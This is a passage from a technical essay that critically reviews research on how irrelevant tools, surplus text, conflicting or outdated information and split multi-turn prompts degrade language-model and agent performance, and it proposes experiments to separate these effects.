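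The extra length is an unlikely explanation. At step 100, the typical prompt had 6,668 tokens with the block and about 5,861 without it. The block also had little or no visible effect on the rest of the task. The model made errors in copying codes and adding the two numbers in 0.58% of the relevant steps with the block and 0.77% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Useful text also made the count fail, so this is less clearly a case of confusion than it first appears. In another set of runs, the block listed the codes the model had already seen, which helped it recognise duplicates. The count still failed in all 20 runs, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. Repeating the task's rules before each record broke the count in 6 of 8 runs.

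Serval then tried to isolate the effect of relevance by replacing the useful codes with codes that never occurred in the ledger, keeping the layout and length almost the same. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list. The comparison wasn't precise enough to prove that the lists were equally harmful, but it gave no sign that irrelevance was the problem. Serval had predicted that relevance would matter, and withdrew an earlier claim that the content of the blocks was to blame.

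The layout of the prompt may be a better explanation. The harness added each block only to the current message, not to the history. The prompt was therefore a long series of bare records followed by one with a block in front of it, which may have interrupted the pattern the model was using to count. With the useful list, the model's first mistake was most often a failure to add 1, not a number taken from the block. This result doesn't fit Breunig's definition well, because the added text was sometimes useful and the model doesn't seem to have used it to produce the wrong count.

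Here too, reminders from a program with access to the true count kept the model's count correct. When the harness put a reminder after the irrelevant block at every step, the count never failed in 20 runs of 200 steps. It failed in 15 runs with the block alone, and in 19 when Serval replaced the reminder with neutral text of the same length.

It is less clear how much irrelevant text affects thinking models. Breunig wrote in 2025 that large models, "especially reasoning models", were getting better at ignoring superfluous content, but he cited no test. Serval switched thinking off, and Niu et al. and Lepori et al. studied non-thinking models, so none of their results support or contradict him. Rerunning Serval's ledger with thinking on would be an easy way to check, and worth doing because thinking removed self-conditioning in the same family of models.

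### How surplus tools enter the context

The harness puts tool definitions in the context, typically giving each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The full-context prompt in *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with large sets of interdependent tools, shows the simplest arrangement. It gives the format for a tool call and then lists every available tool with its description, even if the task needs only one.

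Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and any compatible agent can connect to it. *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) reports that one public directory listed more than 4,400 servers by April 2025. Connecting to a server takes little effort, so an agent can end up with dozens of tools it doesn't need.

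Suppose the date-parser agent has one tool that runs the tests and another that checks the code's style. After editing the parser, it calls the style checker by mistake, gets the message "no problems found" and concludes that the bug is gone. That false conclusion is now in the context, and if later steps rely on it, confusion has led to poisoning. An agent can also call a tool when it needs none, give the right tool the wrong arguments, or call a tool that doesn't exist. A benchmark may count all of these as failures, but surplus tools aren't equally likely to cause each one.

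### The Berkeley irrelevance test

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests one of these errors separately. In its irrelevance test, the model receives a request and some tools that can't help with it, and the correct response is to call none of them. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for software that runs the benchmark, lists two sets of such requests in the fourth version, with 240 and 884 samples. Together they make up 22% of the benchmark's 5,106 samples. The requests are mostly short, averaging 86 and 199 characters in the two sets, so a model can fail this test without a long history.

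Breunig wrote about the leaderboard in June 2025, when it was on its third version. He said that every model did worse with more than one tool, and that all models occasionally called irrelevant ones. The second claim is based on a useful test, but the test shows only that models sometimes call a tool when they should call none. It doesn't compare the same request with few and many tools, so a model might fail just as often with one irrelevant tool as with 50. A tendency to call something whenever tools are available would be enough to explain the errors.

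The first claim is closer to what he needed, but it compares leaderboard categories that use separate sets of requests, and the requests that come with several tools may be harder for other reasons. A controlled test would add tools to the same requests. The scores may also have changed a lot since then. In the benchmark's paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) report that the best models already did very well at single-turn calls and had more trouble with memory, changing circumstances and long tasks.

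### One query with 46 tools

Breunig's "striking example" of confusion comes from *Less is More*, by Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues (2024), who wanted to run agents on small devices with limited computing power. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which stores its parameters at lower precision to save memory. The model failed to choose the right tool when given all 46 tools from GeoEngine, a benchmark of geographical tasks, but succeeded when given 19.

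This was one query, a request to plot captions for images of the UK from autumn 2009. Breunig described it correctly in his first post, but in the second he wrote that the model "fails a benchmark when given 46 tools". In fact, Paramanayakam and colleagues report that the same compressed model succeeded on 57.0% of GeoEngine queries, all of which come with 46 tools. They don't explain how they chose the 19 tools for the example, so they may have removed the ones most likely to cause a mistake. A model can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance.

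The example rules out a missing tool definition as the cause of the failure, because the context window held 16,000 tokens in both cases and could fit all 46 definitions. The model also succeeded with 19 tools and a window of 8,000 tokens.

Paramanayakam and colleagues tested the idea more broadly with 230 queries from GeoEngine and 230 from the Berkeley leaderboard. The model first describes the tools that would help with the query, without seeing any real ones. A search then finds the real tools that best match these descriptions, and the model receives only those. If the match is poor or the call fails, the harness gives the model the full list.

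Breunig reported that this improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance on the Berkeley queries "by 44%", but the paper states that the success rate rose *to* 44.2%. The size of the gain is unclear because the text doesn't give the starting point and the researchers used four compressed versions of the model. A separate table gives these versions success rates of 20.4% to 44.4%, apparently without the new method, so the improvement could have been anything from about 24 points to nothing. On GeoEngine, the method raised success to 56%, no better than the 57.0% that the table gives for the version in the example.

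Compression also seems to have mattered more than the number of tools, at least for the Berkeley queries. The uncompressed Llama model scored 63.0%, well above the compressed versions even when they used the new method. After the method narrowed the choice of tools, the compressed model picked the right one in 93.8% of cases but completed only 44.2% of the queries. Most of the remaining failures must have come from using the right tool incorrectly, such as giving it arguments of the wrong type, which a shorter list can't be expected to fix.

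Other models gave mixed results. Hermes 2 Pro 8B reached a success rate of about 71% on the Berkeley queries, a significant improvement according to the researchers, while Mistral 8B didn't improve. Mistral did finish 77% faster and use 18% less power, as Breunig noted, so a shorter list of tools can be worthwhile even when it doesn't prevent mistakes.

### The thresholds of 30 and 100 tools

Breunig took two limits on the number of tools from *RAG-MCP*, and both sound widely applicable. In his second post, he wrote that choosing the right tools becomes critical above 30 because their descriptions begin to overlap, and that beyond 100 the model, DeepSeek-V3, was "virtually guaranteed to fail".

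The paper doesn't support these limits as stated. Qwen-max chose and used the tools, and DeepSeek-V3 only graded the answers. The numbers also refer to MCP servers, each of which can offer several tools. *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes RAG-MCP as a method that finds the best-matching server and gives the model all of that server's tools.

In their stress test, Gan and Sun gave the model 20 web-search tasks and hid one suitable server among increasing numbers of others. Their chart shows success or failure by the server's "position". Success was above 90% for positions below 30, varied for positions 31 to 70, and was rare beyond about 100. The position may not equal the number of servers in the prompt. If the right server was at position 100 in a list of 1,000, for example, the failure might have come from its position, the length of the list or both.

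The prompt may not have contained every description when these failures occurred. The method section describes a test in which the model receives all of them, but the results section attributes the decline to falling "retrieval precision", a property of the search program that picks servers for the model. If so, the chart shows how well the proposed remedy works as the collection grows, and shows little about how many tools it takes to confuse a model. Either way, the study used one model and one type of task, so it can't establish a general limit.

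The main comparison in the paper is also less informative than it looks.

| What the model received | Right server chosen | Average prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions | 13.62% | 2,134 tokens |
| Descriptions that matched keywords in the task | 18.20% | 1,646 tokens |
| The single best match from a search | 43.13% | 1,084 tokens |

Breunig is right that search tripled the accuracy, but he described it as a way to select fewer than 30 tools. In this comparison, the model saw only one server, so the 43.13% mainly measures how often the search found the right one. The improvement shows that the search program chose better than the model did, but not that the model would have chosen well from a shorter list.

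The low score with all the descriptions in the prompt is also puzzling. That prompt was only about 2,000 tokens long and probably held no more than a few dozen descriptions, yet Gan and Sun report success above 90% at low positions in the stress test. They don't state how many servers the comparison included. They report 20 trials for each method, but none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 20, so they must have averaged over something else that they don't describe.

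### Searching for tools instead of listing them

Later work has improved the search. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a search over 121 tools from five MCP servers. When it returned three tools for each request, the right one was among them 97.1% of the time and usually came first. The three definitions took up 99.6% fewer tokens than the full list. These figures measure only the search, and the model could still choose the wrong tool from the three.

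A small miss rate can matter in a long task. If an agent needs ten different tools and searches for each one separately, it finds all ten with probability 0.971¹⁰, or about 75%, assuming the searches are independent. With the full list, the right tool would always be available. In the extreme-value model, filtering the context likewise reduces the number of competitors from N to a smaller number K, but adds the probability that the filter removes the right record, so it helps only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

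One way to soften this trade-off is to let the agent search again. *ComplexMCP* includes an agent with a tool for finding other tools, which it can use whenever its current ones aren't enough. But the agent has to notice that it's missing a tool, which may be difficult if one it already has looks almost right.

### Tokens, options and overlap

Adding tools to a prompt makes it longer, gives the model more options, and increases the chance that two tool descriptions overlap. Both *Less is More* and *RAG-MCP* changed all three at once, so neither shows why a shorter list might help. An experiment could separate these effects by, for example, testing the same requests with the same correct tools under four conditions.

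| Condition | Tools | Tokens per definition | Total tokens | Tools similar to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Longer definitions | 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 0 |
| More tools | 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0 |
| More similar tools | 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 10 |

The difference between the first two conditions would show the effect of extra tokens, provided the longer definitions added no useful information. The second and third conditions have equal length, so a further drop would come from the number of options. The last two differ only in how many tools resemble the right one. The right tool should appear at the same relative position in every condition.

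Overlap is probably the most important of the three. With the number of records and tokens held fixed, the test with 300 records found some harm from records in the same format but none from unrelated text. This is only indirect evidence about tools, because an agent using tools has to decide what to do as well as find something.

A single near-duplicate tool can cause more errors than dozens of unrelated ones. Suppose an agent has 45 unrelated tools, each with a 0.1% chance of being chosen over the right one, and one near-duplicate with a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the model avoids all 45 unrelated tools with probability 0.999⁴⁵, or 96%, but avoids the near-duplicate only 90% of the time. Rewriting the near-duplicate's description so that the model could easily tell it apart would then prevent more errors than removing all 45 unrelated tools.

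## Context clash between old and new information

The main evidence for context clash is that models do much worse when a user gives them a task piece by piece instead of all at once. Other researchers have found the same drop, including on models from 2026. It is less clear that conflict within the context causes the drop. When one group blanked out the models' earlier replies, the text most likely to conflict with what the user adds later, average scores rose only slightly. There is also good evidence that models sometimes return an old value after a newer one has replaced it, but most of that evidence comes from artificial tests.

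### Four kinds of conflict

At least four different situations fit Breunig's definition of clash. The examples come from the repair of the date parser.

| Conflict | Example | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources disagree | A manual puts the day first, and a forum post puts the month first | Which source is more reliable |
| A newer value has replaced an old one | The context holds the parser file from before and after an edit | Which value came last |
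| Two instructions are incompatible | The harness forbids changes to configuration files, and the user asks for one | Which instruction has priority |
| The model answered too early | The agent writes a parser for one date format, and the user then mentions a second | Everything the user has asked for so far |

A premature answer is the only one of these conflicts where one side always comes from the model. It resembles poisoning, where a model's error persists, but the early answer may have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

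### One problem in five messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the Microsoft and Salesforce study that Breunig used to illustrate clash. The researchers split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. Together, the pieces had to contain all the original information, and the later ones had to make sense in any order.

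In one of the school maths problems, a boy named Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the same information arrives in five messages.

| Message | What the user reveals | Answer supported so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know when Jay will be ready | None |
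| 2 | Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

The user's messages don't contradict one another, since Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour while 8 melt. A conflict arises only if the model answers "3 hours" after the fourth message, because that answer is still in the context when the fifth arrives.

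Suppose the model tries to repair its answer instead of starting again. It calculates that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, adds the 1.2 hours Jay needs to make 24 more, and answers 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra time. This invented repair shows how an early answer could mislead a model that has all the facts. The study can therefore provide evidence about premature answers, but not about disagreeing sources, replaced values or incompatible instructions.

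In the experiment, GPT-4o mini played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next, reworded it to suit the conversation, and revealed at most one piece per message. Nobody told the model under test that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the model could therefore try several times, which should have given it an advantage over a single attempt at the full prompt.

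### The 39% drop

The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about 20 documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces, with scores averaging 39% lower than on the original prompts.

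As a control, the researchers put all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. The models then scored about 95% as well as on the original prompts, so missing information and awkward wording explain little of the drop. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Original prompt | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
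| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

OpenAI's o3 achieved 98.1% of its score on the original prompts when given the bulleted list, and 64.1% when given separate messages. Breunig reported these percentages as o3's scores, but its average score across the six tasks fell from about 70 to 43.

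Length probably doesn't explain most of this. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were already much less reliable with two pieces, when the conversation was still very short.

A seventh task suggests that splitting a prompt isn't harmful in itself. The same two models translated German documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole document. New sentences add to a translation without changing the earlier ones, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Splitting thus seems to do the most harm when later information overturns earlier work, as one would expect if conflict were the cause. However, the translation score may miss problems that extend across sentences.

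### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the drop into a small loss of ability, which they call aptitude, and a large loss of reliability. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the model's scores over the ten runs, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the pieces came in separate messages, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

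This conclusion depends heavily on the two measures. On a task with only right and wrong answers, they work like this:

| Correct runs out of 10 | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that succeeds three times in ten gets the same aptitude score as one that succeeds eight times in ten, so a model's chance of success can fall a long way without lowering its score. The results therefore don't show that the models' ability was nearly intact. But models could still solve many of the split problems on a good run, so starting a new conversation may help.

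The researchers also tried to make the models more consistent by setting the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in a model's choice of words. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 on the original prompts, but it was still about 30 points on the split prompts. Apparently, a small difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

### Newer models and other tasks

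ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named the study one of its outstanding papers. Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the newer tests compared separate messages with the bulleted list. Measured that way, the original loss would be about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than reported.

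Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with 627 instructions and five models, two of them from 2026. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Drop from full prompt to separate messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.224 |

Grok 4.5 had the highest scores on full prompts but not the smallest drop in conversation, so a model's score on full prompts is a poor predictor of how well it will perform in a conversation. Scores dropped most on tool calls and database queries, and least on summaries.

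*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found the drop in question answering, both when models answered from memory and when a search program supplied passages. Search introduces another possible cause, because splitting a question changes what the program finds even if the meaning stays the same. A model may then answer wrongly because it never received the right passage, even if nothing in its context conflicts.

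The size of the drop in these tests isn't a direct estimate of the drop in ordinary chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined real conversations and found that 36.4% of the users' messages were self-contained. An early answer is less likely to interfere with a request that doesn't build on it.

### How much the early answers contribute

Laban and colleagues suspected that the models answered too soon and then relied on those answers. On the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the messages and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. But a model that waits has seen more of the problem before it tries, and the problems that models attempt early may differ from those they attempt late. The pattern is also less regular than the researchers claim. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did worse when its first attempt came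 in the last fifth than when it came in the fourth.

The length of the answers also suggests that models build on their drafts. Correct programs from split conversations were on average 27% longer than those from full prompts, perhaps because the models kept adding to old code instead of rewriting it.

A better test came from a possible remedy. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user restated all the pieces in one message, and the model got a last attempt. It then had the same information in one place as in the bulleted-list condition, but with the whole conversation before it. These are average scores over four tasks:

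| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The restatement recovered roughly half of the loss. The earlier conversation probably caused the remaining loss of 14 to 18 points, since the last message contained everything the models needed. But the cause could be the user's earlier messages, the models' answers, or the added length of the context.

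Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the early answers caused most of the drop. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. That gain is roughly a seventh of the average drop across the five models, which was about 0.186, so the early answers don't seem to explain most of it.

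The researchers also checked whether the gain came from shortening the context. In 264 conversations, they repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the reply it replaced. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short placeholder. The content of the replies must therefore have mattered, at least in this subset.

The small average gain combines large gains and large losses. Blanking the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tool calls but lowered them by 0.133 on Python functions, and DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The blanked replies would have included useful drafts and calculations as well as mistaken ones. Losing the useful ones may have cancelled out part of the gain, so the harm from conflicting answers may be greater than 0.027.

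To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full prompt. They blanked one reply at a time and had the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these changes improved the result. On tasks with right and wrong answers, at least one change turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

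Chance could explain part of these figures, because the researchers tried about six changes per conversation. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding on any rerun, at least one of six reruns would succeed 47% of the time even if blanking the replies made no difference. But chance probably doesn't explain everything, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

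*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it rather than from a loss of ability. The researchers added a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the assistant sees them. This significantly reduced the drop. The result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out conflict, because a clear instruction might also help a model disregard an earlier wrong answer.

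A model can also fail because it overlooks a message. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message. By the eighth message, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. A model that neglects the middle of a conversation this way could miss a requirement even if it never answered prematurely.

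Premature answers therefore probably cause some of the drop, and more on some tasks than on others. The experiments don't show that clash causes the whole 39%.

### Values that a newer one has replaced

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information makes newer information harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for a similar effect. For example, if a patient's record gives a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, a model asked for the current value should ignore the first two readings and answer 125.

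In the main experiment, the prompt listed words for 46 categories, such as tools and landforms. Each new word replaced the previous one for its category, and updates to different categories were mixed at random. After 3 to 400 updates per category, the model had to give the latest word for each.

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by a similar number of percentage points. For example, a model that fell from 90% to 80% between 10 and 20 updates would be expected to reach 70% at 40. The medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the large models still did fairly well, but every medium-sized model except one had fallen to zero. Among 30 open models, size predicted resistance to old values, but context window length did not.

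The wrong answers are good evidence that old values interfered. With few updates, most were words that had come just before the correct one in the same category. With more updates, the models gave words from much earlier in the prompt, and eventually some that weren't in it.

Wang and Sun's control for length is less convincing. They kept the list the same and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories, and less than 5% of the time with all 46. Neither length nor the number of old values can explain this difference, because both stayed the same while the model had to do more. A more direct control would replace the old values with unrelated entries of the same length.

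The order of the updates also had a large effect on accuracy. When all the updates to one category were grouped together, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed. The grouped list contained as many old values as the mixed one, so the number of old values alone doesn't determine how much accuracy drops.

Old values can be harmless, as Serval's ledger shows. By the end of each undisturbed run, the history contained about 400 outdated counts, yet Qwen3 8B never miscounted. It had only one value to track, and the latest count was always in its previous reply.

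The same model had more trouble with the ledger's codes, and increasingly mistook new ones for old ones. On one machine, this happened once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. Serval calls this compatible with proactive interference from the accumulated codes, but context length and the number of steps also grew.

Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to disregard all earlier updates to a category, but it helped little, raising accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. In many of the remaining errors, the models answered with values from just before the instruction.

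Adding a fake exchange to the prompt worked better. The user asked for the current values, the model appeared to answer, and the user then announced a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The models may have treated the earlier updates as part of a finished task.

Versions of the models that reasoned before answering did no better in three of four comparisons. The researchers could test these versions only up to about 100 updates because their reasoning became too long. Testing ended in May 2025, so it doesn't cover the reasoning models released since.

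LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat assistants' long-term memory, uses more natural material and includes questions about facts that changed during earlier conversations. Chroma combined these questions with other kinds from the benchmark to compare full and shortened records, so the overall gap doesn't show how often models gave an outdated fact.

### Instructions that the user has withdrawn

Users also change their minds, and then their messages actually contradict one another. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark for this situation. It turns tasks with automatic scoring into dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request before the model carries it out. The final task stays the same, so the original scoring still works.

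In a test with 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues included more outdated information. Dialogues with more withdrawn requests are probably also longer, so this decline alone doesn't prove that the contradictions lowered the scores. Across eight models, there were also significantly fewer fully correct solutions when requests changed during the dialogue than when the model received the final task directly.

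To test whether the models had merely lost track of what the user wanted, the researchers gave them the correct final version of the request. Performance improved but remained below the level the models reached when they got the request in a single message. The old requests, or something else about the dialogue, must have continued to hurt performance even when the models had the right instructions. Laban and colleagues also found that restating the request in full recovered only part of the loss.

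In IntentFlux, the model should always follow the user's latest wish. But two instructions can also conflict while both remain in force, as when the harness forbids changes to configuration files and the user asks for one. The order of the messages then doesn't determine which instruction has priority, so the model has to know this some other way. Codex gives its model labels that indicate priority, but a model might not follow them.

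A fair test of such labels should include the same request with and without the harness's rule. A model that leaves the configuration file alone when the rule is present may have understood the priority, or it may ignore all user requests of that type. If it makes the change once the rule is removed, the second explanation is ruled out. IntentFlux doesn't make this comparison, so its results don't show how well models handle ranked instructions.

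### Sources that disagree

Research on knowledge conflicts covers both disagreement between passages in the context and disagreement between a passage and what the model learned in training. Only the first fits Breunig's definition of clash, which requires both sides to be in the context. Fu and colleagues studied the second.

Two experiments described earlier, GPT-4o's search for a fact among decoys and Gao, Chen and Huang's test with misleading documents, come closer to testing disagreement within the context. In both cases, the researchers had decided in advance which text was right. But two equally credible documents may disagree with no indication of which is correct, for example if a manual and a server log imply different date formats. The best response might then be to report both formats or to check the server. A test that accepts only one answer would count reporting both as a failure,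 and it wouldn't show whether a model that chose correctly had noticed the disagreement. Noticing it matters a great deal for an agent, which can often look for more evidence.

### How far the results apply to agents

Most of these experiments concern conversations or single questions. The table shows what the models had to do in each.

| Study | Conflict | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Premature answers | Answered one request spread over several messages |
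| Wang and Sun | Replaced values | Answered one question about a long list |
| Serval | Replaced values | Filled in a ledger over 400 steps, without tools |
| Zhang and colleagues | Withdrawn instructions | Gave an answer or took an action after the user had changed the request |

Even the tool-call task in the split-prompt studies tested only whether the model wrote the right calls. The model received no results from those calls and didn't have to choose what to do next. The 39% drop is therefore not an estimate of how often clash causes agents to fail.

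Agents could do better or worse than these models. A coding agent can run a test or reopen a file to find out which of two statements is true, whereas a model answering questions about Jay's snowballs has only what the user said. But an agent may write dozens of provisional conclusions before a user sees any of them, and each could conflict with a later result.

The old copy of the parser file is a simpler case, since the newer version is correct. The larger models Wang and Sun tested made no mistakes when each of 46 categories had three values, so a single outdated copy may do little harm. The risk is probably greater when an agent has edited several files many times, because old and new versions are then mixed throughout its history.

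## Where the four categories overlap and what they leave out

The outdated copy of the parser file could cause context clash because it conflicts with the newer copy, poisoning because it misdescribes the file on disk, and confusion because the agent no longer needs it. Breunig's categories overlap because each one is based on a different property of the text. All four concern harmful text in the context, so they don't cover missing information or useful information that the model overlooks.

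### Four properties that can occur together

| Term | Property of the text | What the model also has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It is false | Refer to it repeatedly |
| Distraction | There is too much of it | Over-focus on it and neglect its training |
| Confusion | It is irrelevant | Use it and give a worse response |
| Clash | It conflicts with other text in the context | Nothing specific |

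A single passage can be true or false, relevant or irrelevant, and consistent or inconsistent with the text around it. Of the eight possible combinations, one has no faults, three have one, and four have two or three. Length is a property of the whole context, and a context that is too long can contain passages of any of these eight kinds.

The faults can occur together, but that doesn't show how often they do, and they probably aren't independent. If most of the context is true, a false statement is more likely than a true one to contradict something else in it, so the conditions for poisoning and clash should often occur together.

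The last column rules out some cases, such as a false statement that the agent never mentions again. Clash has no such condition, so its definition, taken literally, would include a context with two conflicting files even if the agent always used the right one.

Breunig's categories of distraction and clash may overlap, because distraction can also involve a conflict, in its case between the context and what the model learned in training.

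### One experiment with three names

The same experiment has been described as clash, confusion and poisoning. Laban and colleagues split prompts across several messages, and the models did worse. Breunig uses this experiment to illustrate clash, but when he explains the result he writes, "The answer is Context Confusion". He then says that wrong early answers stay in the context and influence the final one. By his own definitions this can't be confusion, because he separates the two by saying that the bad text in a clash "isn't irrelevant". His explanation fits poisoning at least as well, since an error enters the context and the model later relies on it. Vishnyakova, restating the four terms in 2026, writes in her account of clash that the early attempts "poisoned the final reasoning".

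Repetition is just as ambiguous, because a developer who sees an agent repeat itself can't tell from that alone whether the problem is poisoning or distraction. Breunig writes that an agent with poisoned goals would repeat behaviours in pursuit of something impossible, and Google's report on the Pokémon agent calls poisoning "highly related" to looping. But Breunig also presents repeated actions as the main sign of distraction.

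Researchers also use "distraction" for what Breunig calls confusion. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), which presents test material for models that handle images and text, describes work that treats distraction as a failure caused by irrelevant material in the prompt. *No More, No Less* (2026) measures how reliably agents working in a computer terminal ignore distractors, which it calls "distraction resistance". One model, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 88% when the distractors contained nothing specific to the task, 68% when they matched the agent's workspace and 50% when they were closely related to the task. The decline is good evidence that resemblance makes distractors harder to ignore, but it doesn't show whether a long history makes an agent neglect its training, which is what Breunig means by distraction.

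### Cases that the definitions don't settle

Suppose the date-parser agent notes at step 2 that the parser has no time-zone table, adds one at step 3, and still relies on the note at step 50. Breunig defines poisoning as an error that makes it into the context. The note was true when it entered the context, so on that reading this isn't poisoning. It is poisoning if a statement only has to be false when the model relies on it. The note also clashes with the new version of the file if that version is still in the context, but not if compaction has removed it.

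*AgentAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in agents' trajectories, avoids this problem with a single category for "stale or contaminated context" that distorts later decisions. This makes failures easier to count but hides a practical difference between stale and contaminated context. Checking each statement as it enters the context could catch a hallucination, but would not catch a note that becomes false later.

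An agent may also correct its own mistake. Suppose it blames the time-zone code and later writes that this was wrong and the configuration file is at fault. The context now contains a falsehood and a contradiction, but if the agent follows the correction, there is no failure to explain. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) found that such recoveries are common even in runs that fail for another reason. Annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed trajectories and identified one error in each as responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 (61.9%). Another 22 were never repaired but did no visible harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. If the date-parser agent returned to the time-zone code despite its correction, both poisoning and clash would describe the failure.

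One kind of failure can also lead to another. Suppose the agent reads irrelevant minutes of a meeting about office parking, sees dates with the day first, and writes in its notes that the server uses that format. Later steps rely on the note. The error began as confusion but became poisoning once it was in the notes, so deleting the minutes at that point would not help.

A scheme with one label per run can record how an error began or how it persisted, but not both. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, labels the first subtask that goes wrong, because everything after it may be a consequence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run, because causes may interact. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the onset, evolution and recovery of failures separately in 1,794 trajectories of coding agents.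 Breunig's terms would probably work best in a scheme like this, where the onset in the example would be labelled confusion and the evolution poisoning.

The hardest case to classify is a false tool result that looks normal. Suppose the test program reads an old cached result and reports that every test passes. The report is short and relevant, so it causes neither distraction nor confusion, and nothing else in the context contradicts it, so there is no clash. Breunig's phrase "hallucination or other error" is broad enough to cover it, but an error only counts as poisoning if the agent refers to it repeatedly. If the agent reads the report once, announces that the bug is gone and stops, none of the four terms applies, even though the false report caused the mistake.

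Someone who reads only the transcript can't detect this error either. TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' diagnostic program, records an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the text that the statement violates. It has a separate category for abnormal responses from the environment, but a report of passing tests looks normal.

### Turning the categories into tests

Changing the context and rerunning the agent can reveal more than sorting the text into categories. Suppose a researcher saves the date-parser run at step 60. The context contains the agent's false note that the server puts the day first, a history of dozens of edits to the time-zone code, the parking minutes, and both copies of the parser file. The researcher restarts the agent 100 times from there, and it repairs the parser in 30 of those runs. In each later test, the researcher changes one part of the context.

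| Category | Change to the context | What an improvement suggests | Category that may predict the same result |
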